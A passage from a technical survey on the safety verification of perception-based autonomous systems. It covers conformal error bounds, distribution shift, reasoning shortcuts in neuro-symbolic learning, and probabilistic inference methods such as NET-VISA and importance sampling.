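If perception is much worse in some states than in others, a single limit on perception error makes the proof needlessly pessimistic. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) therefore divides the possible states into regions and calculates a limit for each. It splits the total permitted risk between the regions, so with seven regions and a total risk of 5%, each region gets about 0.7%. An ordinary worst-case analysis then calculates every state the system could reach if the errors stay within these limits.

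The method was tested on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a weak car has to swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A network estimates the car's position from an image, while the controller receives the true speed. With a single error limit, the range of positions the car might occupy at some step grew to 0.939, more than half the track's length of 1.8. With seven regions, the widest range was 0.115, about eight times narrower, though limits that vary with time instead of position already reduced it to 0.225.

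The same researchers extended the method in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025). This time they compared it only with time-varying bounds, a tougher comparison.

| Task | Measure | Limits by region | Limits by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Total width of possible positions | 4.360 | 5.508 |
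| Mountain Car | Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car | Total area of possible positions | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car | Proven distance from the walls | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |

For Mountain Car, the set of possible positions shrank by 21%, but the calculation took five times as long. The one-tenth-scale racing car gained only about half a percent in area and a centimetre of proven distance from the walls. However, its errors stayed within the regional limits in 97.5% of test runs, above the 95% target, compared with 94.6% for the time-based limits in the table.

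These guarantees still allow 1 run in 20 to exceed the error limits, and they give no protection in those runs. A researcher can choose a lower risk, but the limits then depend on the few largest errors in the sample and may become too large for the proof to succeed.

### When new conditions differ from old ones

The Mountain Car experiment also illustrates that conformal prediction can handle a network that performs badly in new conditions, provided that engineers measure its errors in those conditions. Geng and colleagues trained the network on images with different levels of contrast, then added blur that it had not seen in training. The limits still held in about 95% of test runs because the researchers had measured the errors on blurred images too. If they had calculated the limits from sharp images and then blurred the test images, the guarantee would not have applied.

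Distribution shift also affects Markov chains. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes a fixed distribution of images and a representative sample. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on planning a safe path around other moving agents, warns that a guarantee based on earlier data may no longer hold when the environment changes.

Engineers can respond by analysing each condition separately. Watson and colleagues did this for TaxiNet by dividing the images into bright and dark ones. The two groups differ in the kinds of error the network makes as well as in the error rate. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight, the network reported this correctly in 964 bright images and reported a left heading in 44. In dark images, it was correct in 499 cases and reported a left heading in 621. If the network keeps reporting a left heading, the controller will keep steering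 the aircraft to the right.

They then calculated the chance of failure over 40 steps for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with at least 90% probability. It was at most 3.0% in bright light and at most 55.1% in the dark. A single table based on all the images gave 30.7%, which is ten times too high for bright light and far too low for the dark. When the light changed halfway, the figure was 32.3% if darkness came second and 36.8% if it came first.

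An operator may not know in advance how the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore prove a rule for stretches of 20 steps that can be bright or dark in any order. If the chance of failure in the next stretch is at most ε in either condition, and surviving the stretch always leaves the aircraft in a position where this is still true, then the chance of failure over k stretches is at most

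1 − (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>

With an ε of 0.306 for TaxiNet, the rule gives a limit of 52% for two stretches and 97% for ten. These limits are too high to be useful, but the rule could give a good guarantee for a system with better perception. Watson and colleagues advise against taking their absolute figures too literally because the model of the aircraft is so coarse.

Separate tables for each condition protect only against changes between conditions that someone has thought of and sampled. They give no guarantee for fog if the sample contains no foggy images. The number of tables also grows quickly as conditions are combined. Ten kinds of light, ten kinds of weather and ten road surfaces make 1,000 combinations, each of which needs its own sample.

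Another response is to allow for an unknown change of limited size, as robust versions of conformal prediction do. *When Environments Shift* and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) both use these methods. One measure of the change is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If this difference is at most half a percentage point, engineers can guarantee a risk of at most 1% in the new conditions by calculating the limit for a 0.5% risk in the old ones. If it could be a full percentage point or more, this method can't guarantee a 1% risk. Engineers also have to justify the assumed size of the change, which they can't do with data from the old conditions.

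### Shift caused by the system itself

A system can change its own data even if the weather and the light stay the same. Suppose engineers measure the braking car's errors, find a limit of 2 metres, and add 2 metres to the braking margin. The car now starts to brake further from the obstacle, where the network may be less accurate. If each extra metre of margin adds half a metre to the error, the engineers find a limit of 3 metres when they measure again. If they keep increasing the margin to match, the next limits are 3.5 and 3.75 metres, and the process settles at 4. But if each extra metre adds 1.2 metres to the error, the limit grows forever.

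Binny and Dixit analyse this process for a robot that moves among other agents. When the robot keeps a greater distance, the other agents react, so predictions based on their old behaviour become less reliable. Their method collects new data with each new controller and recalculates the limits until they stop changing. They prove that this works if the product of two sensitivities is less than 1. One is how strongly the data respond to a change in the limits, and the other is how strongly the limits respond to a change in the data. In the braking example, the product is 0.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. In simulations with two or three agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods.

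The robot might be unsafe while this process is under way. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues address that problem for controllers that rely on a learned model of a system's physics. They update the controller in stages and limit how much the model's error can grow from one stage to the next, so that the guarantee holds throughout. Neither paper tests the idea on a perception network, but Binny and Dixit cite work by Mei and colleagues that describes the same effect when a robot plans its path using bounds on its perception error.

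Markov chains are less vulnerable to this kind of shift. If perception errors push the TaxiNet aircraft towards the edge more often, the model already contains the error rates for the edge. The model goes wrong only if the images taken from a given position change. The regional limits for Mountain Car, by contrast, apply only to the controller that produced the data, and Waite and colleagues leave other controllers to future work.

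### Checks during operation

Engineers can also test for distribution shift after the system enters service. Suppose they have calculated an error limit with a 1% risk of being exceeded and later check it on 1,000 independent new frames. If the risk has not changed, they would expect about 10 errors above the limit. Raising an alarm at 16 or more gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and about an 85% chance of detecting a doubled risk. The test can show that the guarantee no longer holds, but only after the system has been running without it.

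The test also requires the true distances, which a car in normal traffic may not have. Engineers can instead check whether the images look different, but this check might flag a harmless change in colour and miss a rare, dangerous kind of obstacle. The same test would need 10 million frames for a risk of one in a million instead of 1%.

A faster option is to check every image before the controller uses the result. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules from TaxiNet that link patterns of activity inside the network to large errors. If an image matches one of these patterns, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten failed attempts in a row. In the test data, 82.1% of images passed. Among these, the network got the position right in 65.8%, up from 62.4%, and the heading right in 76.0%, up from 70.0%. The calculated chance of failure also fell.

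The improvement is modest, since the network still misjudged the position in about a third of the images that passed. The model also treats failed checks as independent, so it predicts ten in a row only about once in 30 million attempts. In the dark, aborts will probably be much more common than that.

### Failures too rare to measure

Even if conditions never changed, measurement alone could not establish the reliability that some systems need. Aviation regulators generally expect a failure that could destroy an aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e<sup>−λt</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, engineers need this probability to be no more than 0.05, which means

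t ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of driving without a failure. One vehicle would need around 340,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 running day and night would need 34 years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to 4.7 billion hours. Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles by 2026, which is about 10 million hours at an average of 20 miles per hour. After a major update to the network, the earlier hours may no longer count.

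Counting frames instead of hours can understate the testing needed, because frames recorded close together are not independent. For the braking car, the union bound allowed a violation of the perception assumption in no more than 1 frame in 36 million. Engineers could support this with 108 million independent frames without a violation. A camera recording 20 frames a second collects that many in 1,500 hours, but 20 pictures of the same parked car are close to being one observation.

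A proof about the core can reduce the amount of data needed, because engineers can count violations of the perception assumption instead of crashes. If at most 1 violation in 1,000 leads to a crash, a crash rate of one in a billion hours allows one violation in a million hours. Engineers can test that with 3 million hours of driving, a thousandth of what they would need if they counted crashes. They then need separate evidence that at most 1 violation in 1,000 leads to a crash, and that this holds for the unusual objects and conditions in which perception is most likely to fail.

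## When learned symbols do not mean what their labels say

Measuring perception errors in a system with dozens of symbols requires marking every pedestrian, traffic light and road sign in every test image. Developers of hybrid systems often avoid this work by labelling only the final answer and training the network through the rules. In DeepProbLog, for example, training adjusts the network to make the correct answers more probable, and no one checks the symbols against the image.

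Suppose engineers trained the braking car's distance network this way, using only examples of when to brake at 20 metres per second. At that speed, the rule brakes when the estimated distance is 30 metres or less. A network that outputs 10 metres for every obstacle within 30 metres and 100 metres for everything else would give the right command every time, but its outputs would no longer be distances. At 30 metres per second, the car should start braking about 61 metres from the obstacle. The network would output 100 until the obstacle was 30 metres away, so the car would brake too late and crash.

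Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut: the system gets the right answers from symbols with the wrong meanings.

### A pedestrian read as a red light

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the training data contain only the answers "stop" and "go". A network that swaps the pedestrian and red-light symbols fits this data perfectly. Suppose the network is then reused in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. Because the network labels pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance would ignore them in an emergency.

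| Scene | Symbols from the swapped network | Normal rule | Emergency rule, correct symbols | Emergency rule, swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road, green light | neither | go | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | red light | stop | stop | **go** |
| Red light only | pedestrian | stop | go | stop |
| Both | both | stop | stop | stop |

The ambulance drives at the pedestrian. Its core applies the emergency rule correctly, but the perception assumption is false.

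More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the swapped network gives the right answer in all four scenes. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), the problem can affect any hybrid system whose training objective doesn't reflect the quality of the symbols, not just DeepProbLog.

Training a network to follow rules can also fail in a simpler way. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy any rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. For example, a network that never detects pedestrians satisfies the rule "if there is a pedestrian, brake".

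### When the rules fix the meanings

Let g be the true combination of symbols in a scene, α(g) the combination the network outputs, and β the core, which turns a combination into an answer. In the simplest case, where the network always outputs the same combination for the same g, α is a reasoning shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data,

but α(g) differs from g for at least one possible g.

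This makes it possible to count shortcuts. In the driving example, only one combination leads to "go", so the network must map that one correctly. Three combinations lead to "stop", and the network can map each of them to any of the three without changing the answer. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 networks that fit the data, of which 26 are shortcuts. In general, an answer that follows from M combinations multiplies the number of networks that fit the data by M<sup>M</sup>.

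If the count shows that only the correct meanings fit, training on answers is enough in principle. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), shows that any network that fits the answers perfectly must then have learned the right symbols, provided that the image determines the true symbols, the symbols determine the answer, and the core meets a technical condition, which DeepProbLog does.

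The simplest way to meet this requirement is for every answer to follow from only one combination of symbols, but this is rare. BDD-OIA, a widely used set of real driving images, has 21 yes-or-no symbols and four yes-or-no actions, which gives about two million conceivable combinations but at most 16 answers.

Engineers can also restrict what the network can learn. If the pedestrian symbol can depend only on pedestrians, and the red-light symbol only on red lights, all 26 shortcuts disappear. An empty road with a green light must lead to "go", so each symbol has to be off when its object is absent. A scene with only one of the two objects must lead to "stop", so each symbol has to be on when its object is present.

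This argument holds only if some training scenes have a pedestrian and no red light. If pedestrians in the training data cross only when the car has a red light, the network can ignore them and still get every answer right.

For handwritten digits, the restriction is easy to impose because the same network can read each digit separately. If the training data cover all pairs of digits, their sums then fix the meaning of every digit. But if the task is only to decide whether two binary digits differ, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 is always right. Even where the meanings are fixed, the error in the symbols can be larger than the error in the answers. The overview cites a result by Wang and colleagues that, for two digits, the guaranteed limit on symbol errors shrinks only with the square root of the answer error. Making that limit ten times smaller therefore requires making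 wrong answers a hundred times rarer.

### Answer scores and symbol scores

Marconato and colleagues tested how often training finds the wrong meanings. They trained three kinds of hybrid system on sums of two handwritten digits, using every possible pair, and kept only runs that fitted the answers almost perfectly, 30 for each kind. Between 83% and 100% of these runs learned a shortcut when one network read both digits together, but none did when the network had to read each digit separately.

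They then trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, in which both digits were even or both were odd. An even pair such as 2 and 8 can have the same sum as an odd pair such as 3 and 7, so the network can confuse even and odd digits without getting any sum wrong. In another test, the systems saw just three pairs of digits and had to predict their sum, their product or both.

The table shows their results for DeepProbLog. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a system finds most instances of something and is usually right when it reports one. In every digit task here, the network read each digit separately.

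| Task | Training | F1 for answers | F1 for symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of even pairs and odd pairs | Answers only | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Sums of even pairs and odd pairs | Answers, symbol labels and two extra training objectives | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Three pairs of digits | Sum only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Three pairs of digits | Product only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Three pairs of digits | Sum and product | 100.0 | 99.8 |
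| Real driving images | Answers only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Real driving images | Answers and symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The driving result is the most relevant to safety, but shortcuts explain only part of the low symbol score. A network trained directly on symbol labels reached only 60.3, partly because the labels for left turns were poor. Learning the symbols from answers alone therefore lowered the score by about 21 points. For some actions, the network trained this way assigned every real combination of objects to the same learned combination.

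The real driving images can't be used to test what happens when the rule changes. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) therefore created artificial traffic scenes with the same symbols and actions, and tested the ambulance rule on them. DeepProbLog scored 80 for answers and 49 for symbols under the normal rules, but its answer score fell to 62 under the ambulance rule.

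An ordinary neural network, which has no explicit rules to replace, fell much further, from 93 to 47, though its results varied widely between runs. A system built on CLIP, a network already trained on a huge collection of captioned images, fell only from 90 to 81. These results suggest that broad visual training may help more with a new rule than a symbolic core whose symbols have uncertain meanings, but they don't favour replacing that core with an ordinary network.

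### Checking the rules before deployment

Engineers can use a tool in the benchmark suite to count shortcuts before they train anything. For example, the task of deciding whether an odd number of three binary digits are 1 allows 24 shortcuts if the training data contain every combination and 192 if they contain only one example.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the question as a logic puzzle. Suppose a network has four outputs, A, B, C and D, which should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require only that A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. If each output stands for a different digit, eight assignments satisfy the rules, and seven of them are wrong. Fixing A as 0 leaves two assignments, and also fixing B as 1 leaves only the correct one.

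One way to test whether rules fix the meanings of learned symbols is to check whether swapping any two symbols breaks a rule. Takemura and colleagues prove that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. For example, suppose the only rule for a traffic light is that amber follows green, red follows amber and green follows red. Swapping any two colours breaks this rule, but a network can label green as amber, amber as red and red as green without breaking it.

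The full check uses a logic-solving program to confirm that the intended assignment of meanings to symbols satisfies the rules. The program then excludes that assignment and searches for another that satisfies them. If it finds none, the rules allow only the intended meanings. If it finds one, a repair procedure picks a symbol whose meaning is wrong in that assignment, fixes the symbol to its intended meaning, and searches again.

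Takemura and colleagues prove that ruling out all wrong assignments is coNP-complete, which means that in the worst case it is as hard as showing that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution, although a single wrong assignment is quick to verify once found. Counting the wrong assignments is harder than ruling them out, and finding the smallest set of repairs from a given list is NP-hard.

The search took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks. If each symbol had to have a different meaning, the rules were enough to determine the correct meanings for two tasks involving digits. For both driving tasks, the program stopped counting after finding at least 10,000 wrong assignments. The repair procedure succeeded on the real driving task only after fixing the meanings of all 21 symbols, so the rules added nothing to the direct labels. On the artificial driving task, it failed even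 after 100 attempts, which is puzzling because each attempt should fix one more symbol and there are only 21.

The driving results also depend on how the researchers translated the task into a puzzle. They represented the rules with two to eight artificial examples, so a full training set might exclude many of the wrong assignments. Their theory assumes that every symbol has a different meaning and that all symbols share one list of possible values. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, objects that real tasks don't look like this, since a colour and a shape have different possible values, and a driving system may have 20 separate yes-or-no detectors. Xu shows that a simple way of forcing one task into a shared list makes the theory's symmetry analysis misleading, but doesn't dispute the published counts.

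Xu also compared possible shortcuts with those that trained networks learned in arithmetic tasks. All 94 learned shortcuts occurred where a product was zero. Anything times zero is zero, so the answer reveals nothing about the other digit. Another 12 answers allowed shortcuts in theory, but the networks learned none there. A large count of possible shortcuts therefore shows that the symbols' meanings are undetermined, but it doesn't predict how often training will get them wrong.

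A clean result establishes that only one set of meanings fits the rules, but a network can still misidentify a pedestrian in the dark.

### Recovering the meanings

According to Bortolotti and colleagues, labelling the symbols directly is the only general and certain remedy. But it requires the expensive labels that training on answers was meant to avoid. It can also slightly reduce answer accuracy. In the real driving task, the answer score fell by about three points while the symbol score rose by 21.

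A few well-chosen labels may be enough if the rules also limit what the symbols can mean. In the puzzle with four outputs, two labels ruled out seven wrong assignments. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled image of each digit to specify what its symbol should look like. This is plausible for digits, but one image is a much poorer guide to what pedestrians look like.

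Training on several tasks together can recover the meanings without any symbol labels, as the sum-and-product test shows. In the driving example, engineers could add training answers for the emergency rule. A red light alone would then be the only scene that means "stop" normally and "go" in an emergency, so the network could no longer confuse it with another scene. Three of the 26 shortcuts would remain, all of which confuse "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light", a difference that affects neither rule. But the engineers have to think of the emergency rule before training, and the most dangerous shortcuts only matter under a rule nobody thought of.

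Some remedies need no extra labels or tasks. Developers can train the network to reconstruct the image from its symbols, which discourages it from assigning the same symbol to two different digits, or they can encourage it to use all symbols about equally often. On the even and odd pairs, neither method raised DeepProbLog's symbol score above 0.1. Adding symbol labels to reconstruction raised the score only to 1.9, while combining labels with the second method raised it to 88.0.

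If the meanings can't be recovered, the network's output could at least reflect that uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as spreading probability evenly over all the combinations that can't be distinguished using the data. For a scene that means "stop", the network would assign a probability of one third each to "pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both".

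Many hybrid systems can't express this, because they treat the symbols as independent. In the example, each symbol would have a probability of 2/3, so the system would calculate a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 that neither object is present, and only 8/9 for "stop". Training penalises this, since the correct answer is certain. The penalty disappears only if the network assigns a probability of 1 to at least one symbol, whether or not it is the right one.

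A system that can express uncertainty about what its symbols mean is safer but not necessarily useful. If an ambulance's system assigns a two-thirds probability to a pedestrian at every red light, the ambulance will always stop, and the rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency will have no effect. But engineers can use the uncertainty to decide which symbols to label first.

### What an explanation from the core is worth

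People often value a symbolic core because they can read its reasoning, but that reasoning can rest on mislabeled symbols. When the swapped network stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that the light is red. This accurately describes how the core reached its answer, but it is false about the road. The network complies with every rule, so it is a counterexample to the common belief, described in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023), that learned symbols become easier to understand because they comply with the rules.

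The same problem affects formal verification. If the second network in Xie and colleagues' method learned "stop sign" only through driving decisions, the symbol could apply to red lights and not to some stop signs.

A hybrid system that has learned shortcuts can still be useful. Marconato and colleagues stress in their 2025 overview that its answers can be as accurate as those of a system with correct symbols, and that they still comply with the rules as the core applies them. Someone who needs only correct answers, under unchanged rules and in familiar conditions, may have no reason to care what the symbols mean. But shortcuts undermine the system's explanations and the reuse of its symbols under new rules.

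Advocates can also reply that many hybrid systems don't learn their symbols from answers. Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, propose a screw-fastening robot that gets its symbols from a pretrained vision-language model and from design files. The robot records the source and confidence of each fact, for example 0.70 for the screw's thread size, estimated from the camera, and 1.00 for the hole's thread size, taken from the design file. An inspector could see which of the two facts is more likely to be wrong. The paper describes plans as checkable "with respect to the abstract model and stated assumptions", which is a fair description of what such a check covers. But the robot would also keep adjusting its perception based on the outcomes of its work, which could introduce shortcuts unless someone keeps testing the symbols separately.

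Named symbols make such a test easier. Bortolotti and colleagues could compare DeepProbLog's "pedestrian" symbol directly with labelled images. For the ordinary network, they first had to extract something like a pedestrian symbol from its internal activity, which can introduce errors. The test still requires images in which someone has marked the pedestrians, though this set can be much smaller than a training set.

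## Neural networks inside probabilistic inference

A core that treats every symbol as correct fails when a symbol is wrong, whether because of darkness or a reasoning shortcut. But a core can also allow for errors by calculating how probable each possible scene is, given the network's output. This approach is the closest to Russell's well-founded AI. An explicit probabilistic model determines the conclusion, so in principle the network doesn't have to be right. Engineers can either have the model treat the network's output as evidence that may be wrong, or use the network only to generate possible scenes, which the model then scores.

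### Detections as fallible evidence

Suppose there is an obstacle ahead in 1% of frames. A detector reports 95% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 2% of the frames without one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an obstacle after a report is

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 32%

If a second, independent detector with the same error rates also reports an obstacle, the probability rises to 96%. If the second detector reports nothing, the probability falls to 2.4%, because the missing report is evidence against an obstacle.

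*NET-VISA*, by Arora, Russell and Sudderth, describes the best-tested system of this kind, a program to detect nuclear explosions for the organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The program infers which earthquakes and explosions caused the signals at about 120 seismic stations. The detector at each station is a simple rule, not a neural network. It reports a signal when recent ground motion is much stronger than the longer-term average, and as many as 90% of its detections are false.

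The program's model describes how events produce detections. In the model, events occur at an average rate of 4.6 per hour. The locations of past events determine how 99.9% of the probability is distributed across the Earth, and the remaining 0.1% is spread evenly to allow for an explosion in an unexpected place. For each station and each of 14 types of seismic wave, a formula uses the event's magnitude, depth and distance to calculate the probability that the station detects the wave. Each station also has its own rate of false detections. The program searches for the set of events that best explains both the detections and their absence at other stations. It keeps an event only if it is a more probable explanation than noise.

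The human analysts' final list for one week contained 832 events. NET-VISA found 88.5% of them, compared with 69.7% for the existing automated system, and produced no more false events than that system did. It also found events that the analysts had missed. Denser regional networks recorded 132 events in the continental United States, of which NET-VISA found 14.4% and the analysts found 3.0%.

Since 2018, analysts have used NET-VISA to supplement the treaty's older system, which still produces the standard list of events. Russell therefore slightly overstates NET-VISA's role when he calls it the treaty's operational system in his lecture slides, *The Future of AI*. A review by the treaty organisation (CTBTO, 2023) found that NET-VISA performed better than the older system, but that some of its events don't meet the formal criteria for an event. Enforcing those criteria reduces its performance.

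NET-VISA shows that a system can draw good conclusions from a bad detector if it accounts for the detector's error rates. The conditions were favourable, though, because geophysicists can predict travel times through the Earth fairly well, the stations are far apart, and Arora and colleagues could estimate error rates from more than a million detections that analysts had reviewed. Even so, they acknowledge that some of their independence assumptions are questionable. The model also assumes constant detection rates, but after a very large earthquake the background noise can hide even magnitude 6 aftershocks from most stations.

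Fog could have a similar effect on a car. Suppose that half of all obstacles in fog go undetected in every frame, the same ones each time, while the model still assumes that the detector misses 5% of obstacles, independently in each frame. After three frames without a report, the model puts the probability of an obstacle at about 1 in 750,000, when it is actually about 1 in 190. The perception assumption now concerns error rates instead of setting a limit on errors, but it can still be false.

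### Modelling the raw signal

A detector also discards information before the model can use it. Moore and Russell (2017), in *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, therefore removed the detector and modelled the seismic waveform itself. Their system, SIGVISA, uses formulas from geophysics to predict when a wave arrives and how strong it is. It learns from past recordings how real signals differ from these predictions, and it also uses the similarity between waveforms from events in almost the same place.

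They tested SIGVISA on two weeks of data from the western United States, using a reference list of events based on many additional sensors. When they set SIGVISA so that 51% of its reported events were real, the same share as for the older automated system, it found 19.3% of the events on the list. The older system found 6.4%, NET-VISA 7.3% and human analysts 9%.

The improvement came mainly from places with earlier events to learn from. In a separate test on 24 events with no known earlier event within 50 kilometres, SIGVISA found six, the same number as the older system. Such events are especially important for the treaty, because a secret test could take place anywhere. SIGVISA also needed a lot of computation, using 840 processor cores for 48 hours to analyse the two weeks of data.

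### Why a wrong network can still lead to the right answer

Modelling a raw signal is difficult partly because there are so many possible explanations to try. A neural network can help by proposing the most promising ones. The model then weights each proposal to correct for how often the network proposes it.

Let p(x, y) be the probability that the model assigns to scene x together with image y, and let q(x) be the probability that the network proposes x when it receives that image. The weight is

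w(x) = p(x, y) / q(x)

Suppose f(x) is 1 if scene x contains a pedestrian and 0 if it doesn't. Over many proposals, the average of w(x)f(x) approaches

Σ q(x) × [p(x, y) / q(x)] × f(x) = Σ p(x, y) f(x)

The network's probability q(x) cancels out, which leaves the model's probability of a pedestrian together with this image. In the same way, the average weight alone approaches the model's probability of the image. Dividing the first average by the second gives the model's posterior, the probability of a pedestrian given the image. This requires only that q(x) be above zero for every scene that is possible under the model, because any scene the network never proposes is missing from the sum.

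For example, suppose the model assigns a joint probability of 0.009 to this image and a pedestrian, and 0.001 to this image and an empty road. The posterior probability of a pedestrian is then 90%. A poor network proposes "pedestrian" only 10% of the time and "empty road" the other 90%. Each "pedestrian" proposal gets a weight of 0.009/0.1 = 0.09, and each "empty road" proposal gets 0.001/0.9, or about 0.0011. Out of 1,000 proposals, about 100 are "pedestrian", with a total weight of about 9, and about 900 are "empty road", with a total weight of about 1. The weighted estimate is therefore a 90% chance of a pedestrian, even though the network's figure was 10%.

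### Recovering scenes from images

Computer graphics turns a description of a scene into an image, and inverse graphics works backward, searching for the scene that best explains an image. 3DP3, an inverse graphics system by Gothoskar and colleagues, uses a model of shapes and contacts to check a neural network's proposals. The network, DenseFusion, first estimates each object's position and orientation. The system then tries many changes to this estimate and accepts or rejects each one using a ratio of probabilities similar to the weight above.

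On real images of 21 household objects, 3DP3 located 17 of the objects to within half a centimetre more often than DenseFusion did. For a bowl, 93% of 3DP3's estimates were that accurate, compared with 50% of DenseFusion's. For scissors, the figures were 75% and 20%. But DenseFusion did better on a can of tuna, with 91% to 3DP3's 81%, and 3DP3 was about 20 times slower.

These are substantial corrections, but the researchers had given the system a list of the objects in each scene. The experiment therefore shows that a model can correct an object's estimated position, but not that it can recover an object the network missed, even though missing a pedestrian is the more dangerous error for a self-driving car.

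Later systems are much faster. *Bayes3D* (Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues, 2023) uses no neural network. It compares many possible scenes with a depth image on a graphics processor, first coarsely and then in finer detail. It tracked a camera moving around a single simulated object at 14 to 104 frames per second, depending on the resolution, with average position errors below 0.7 centimetres. To save time, it leaves out part of the probability calculation. This makes the weights slightly wrong, so the answer would not converge exactly to the model's posterior.

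*GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) again uses networks as sources of evidence. Networks estimate depth, motion and visual features from ordinary video, and a probabilistic model groups the results into moving objects. On real videos, GenMatter scored 0.79 for keeping tracked points on the right object, about the same as the 0.78 scored by a neural tracker trained for the task. It processed only 0.8 frames per second with all the data. With one data point in 128, it processed 9.8 frames per second with no significant loss of accuracy, but this is still half the braking car's frame rate. GenMatter also normally keeps only one explanation of the scene at a time, and it does worse when an object is completely hidden for a while.

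### A pedestrian proposed once in a million

The proof that the network's errors cancel out applies to an unlimited number of proposals, but a car has to brake in time. Suppose that an unusual pedestrian, perhaps someone in a costume, leads the network to propose "pedestrian" only once in a million times. The model's posterior is still 90%. The probability that 1,000 proposals include no pedestrian is

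(1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 99.9%

In 99.9% of runs with 1,000 proposals, no proposal includes a pedestrian, so the system calculates a 0% chance of one. In the other 0.1%, a single proposal with a pedestrian has a weight of 0.009/0.000001 = 9,000, while all the empty-road proposals together have a weight of about 1, so the system calculates a 99.99% chance. The weights are correct on average, but no run with 1,000 proposals gives an answer close to the true value of 90%.

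Faster hardware helps only a little. Bayes3D can render 2,048 possible scenes at once. A system that scored this many 100 times a second could score about 10,000 between two frames of the braking car's camera, and would still miss the pedestrian 99% of the time. It would need 3 million proposals for a 95% chance that at least one included a pedestrian. Scoring them would take about 15 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels almost 300 metres.

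The system also has no sign that anything is wrong. Engineers often check whether a few proposals have almost all the weight, which suggests too few samples. Here all 1,000 proposals are empty roads with nearly equal weights, so the check gives a perfect result. In *Measuring the non-asymptotic convergence of sequential Monte Carlo samplers using probabilistic programming*, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2016) call the difficulty of quantifying this kind of error a key limitation of sampling methods. They propose a way to calculate an upper limit on the difference between a sampler's output and the correct posterior.

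This matters for Russell's programme because he wants machines to be cautious when they are uncertain. In its summary of the paper by Lew and colleagues, Russell's research centre explains that such machines need reliable ways to reason about their own uncertainty. A sampler that misses the pedestrian assigns probability 1 to an empty road, so it gives the car no reason to slow down.

The example is extreme, and weighting does correct networks that are less badly wrong. The network has to propose a pedestrian with a probability of only about 0.7% for 1,000 proposals to include one 99.9% of the time. This is a much weaker assumption about perception than assuming the network is right. Engineers could test it on labelled images by checking how much probability the network gives to the true scene. But it is still an assumption about the network, and it is most likely to fail for unusual objects.

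### Broad proposals and their cost

One remedy is to draw some of the proposals from a source that doesn't depend on the network. If a tenth of them come from a broad distribution that chooses "pedestrian" half the time, at least 5% of all proposals will be pedestrians on average. The probability that 1,000 proposals include none is at most about 5 × 10<sup>−23</sup>.

*BayesContact* (Kamireddypalli, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a robot that inserts a peg into a hole. The robot first considers positions spread evenly over the whole search area. Later, most of the positions it considers are small changes to ones that have scored well, but a fixed share still comes from the whole area. Using force measurements as well as depth images, the system improved insertion success by 30% over vision alone.

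The robot has to find only three numbers, two for the hole's position and one for its angle. Broad proposals become less useful as scenes become more complicated, because a proposal has to match the image closely to get a high weight. Suppose a pedestrian could be in any of 100 × 100 places and face in any of 36 directions, which makes 360,000 combinations. If a tenth of the proposals are spread evenly over these combinations, only about 1 in 3.6 million of all proposals is a broad one with the correct place and direction. With two pedestrians, the proportion falls to about 1 in 1.3 trillion.

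Bayes3D searches more efficiently than trying combinations at random. It scores large regions first and then divides the promising ones, so it can reach a precise answer in a few steps. This works well if the correct region scores well at the coarse stage. But a child mostly hidden behind a parked car may barely change the coarse score, and the search may then rarely divide that region further.

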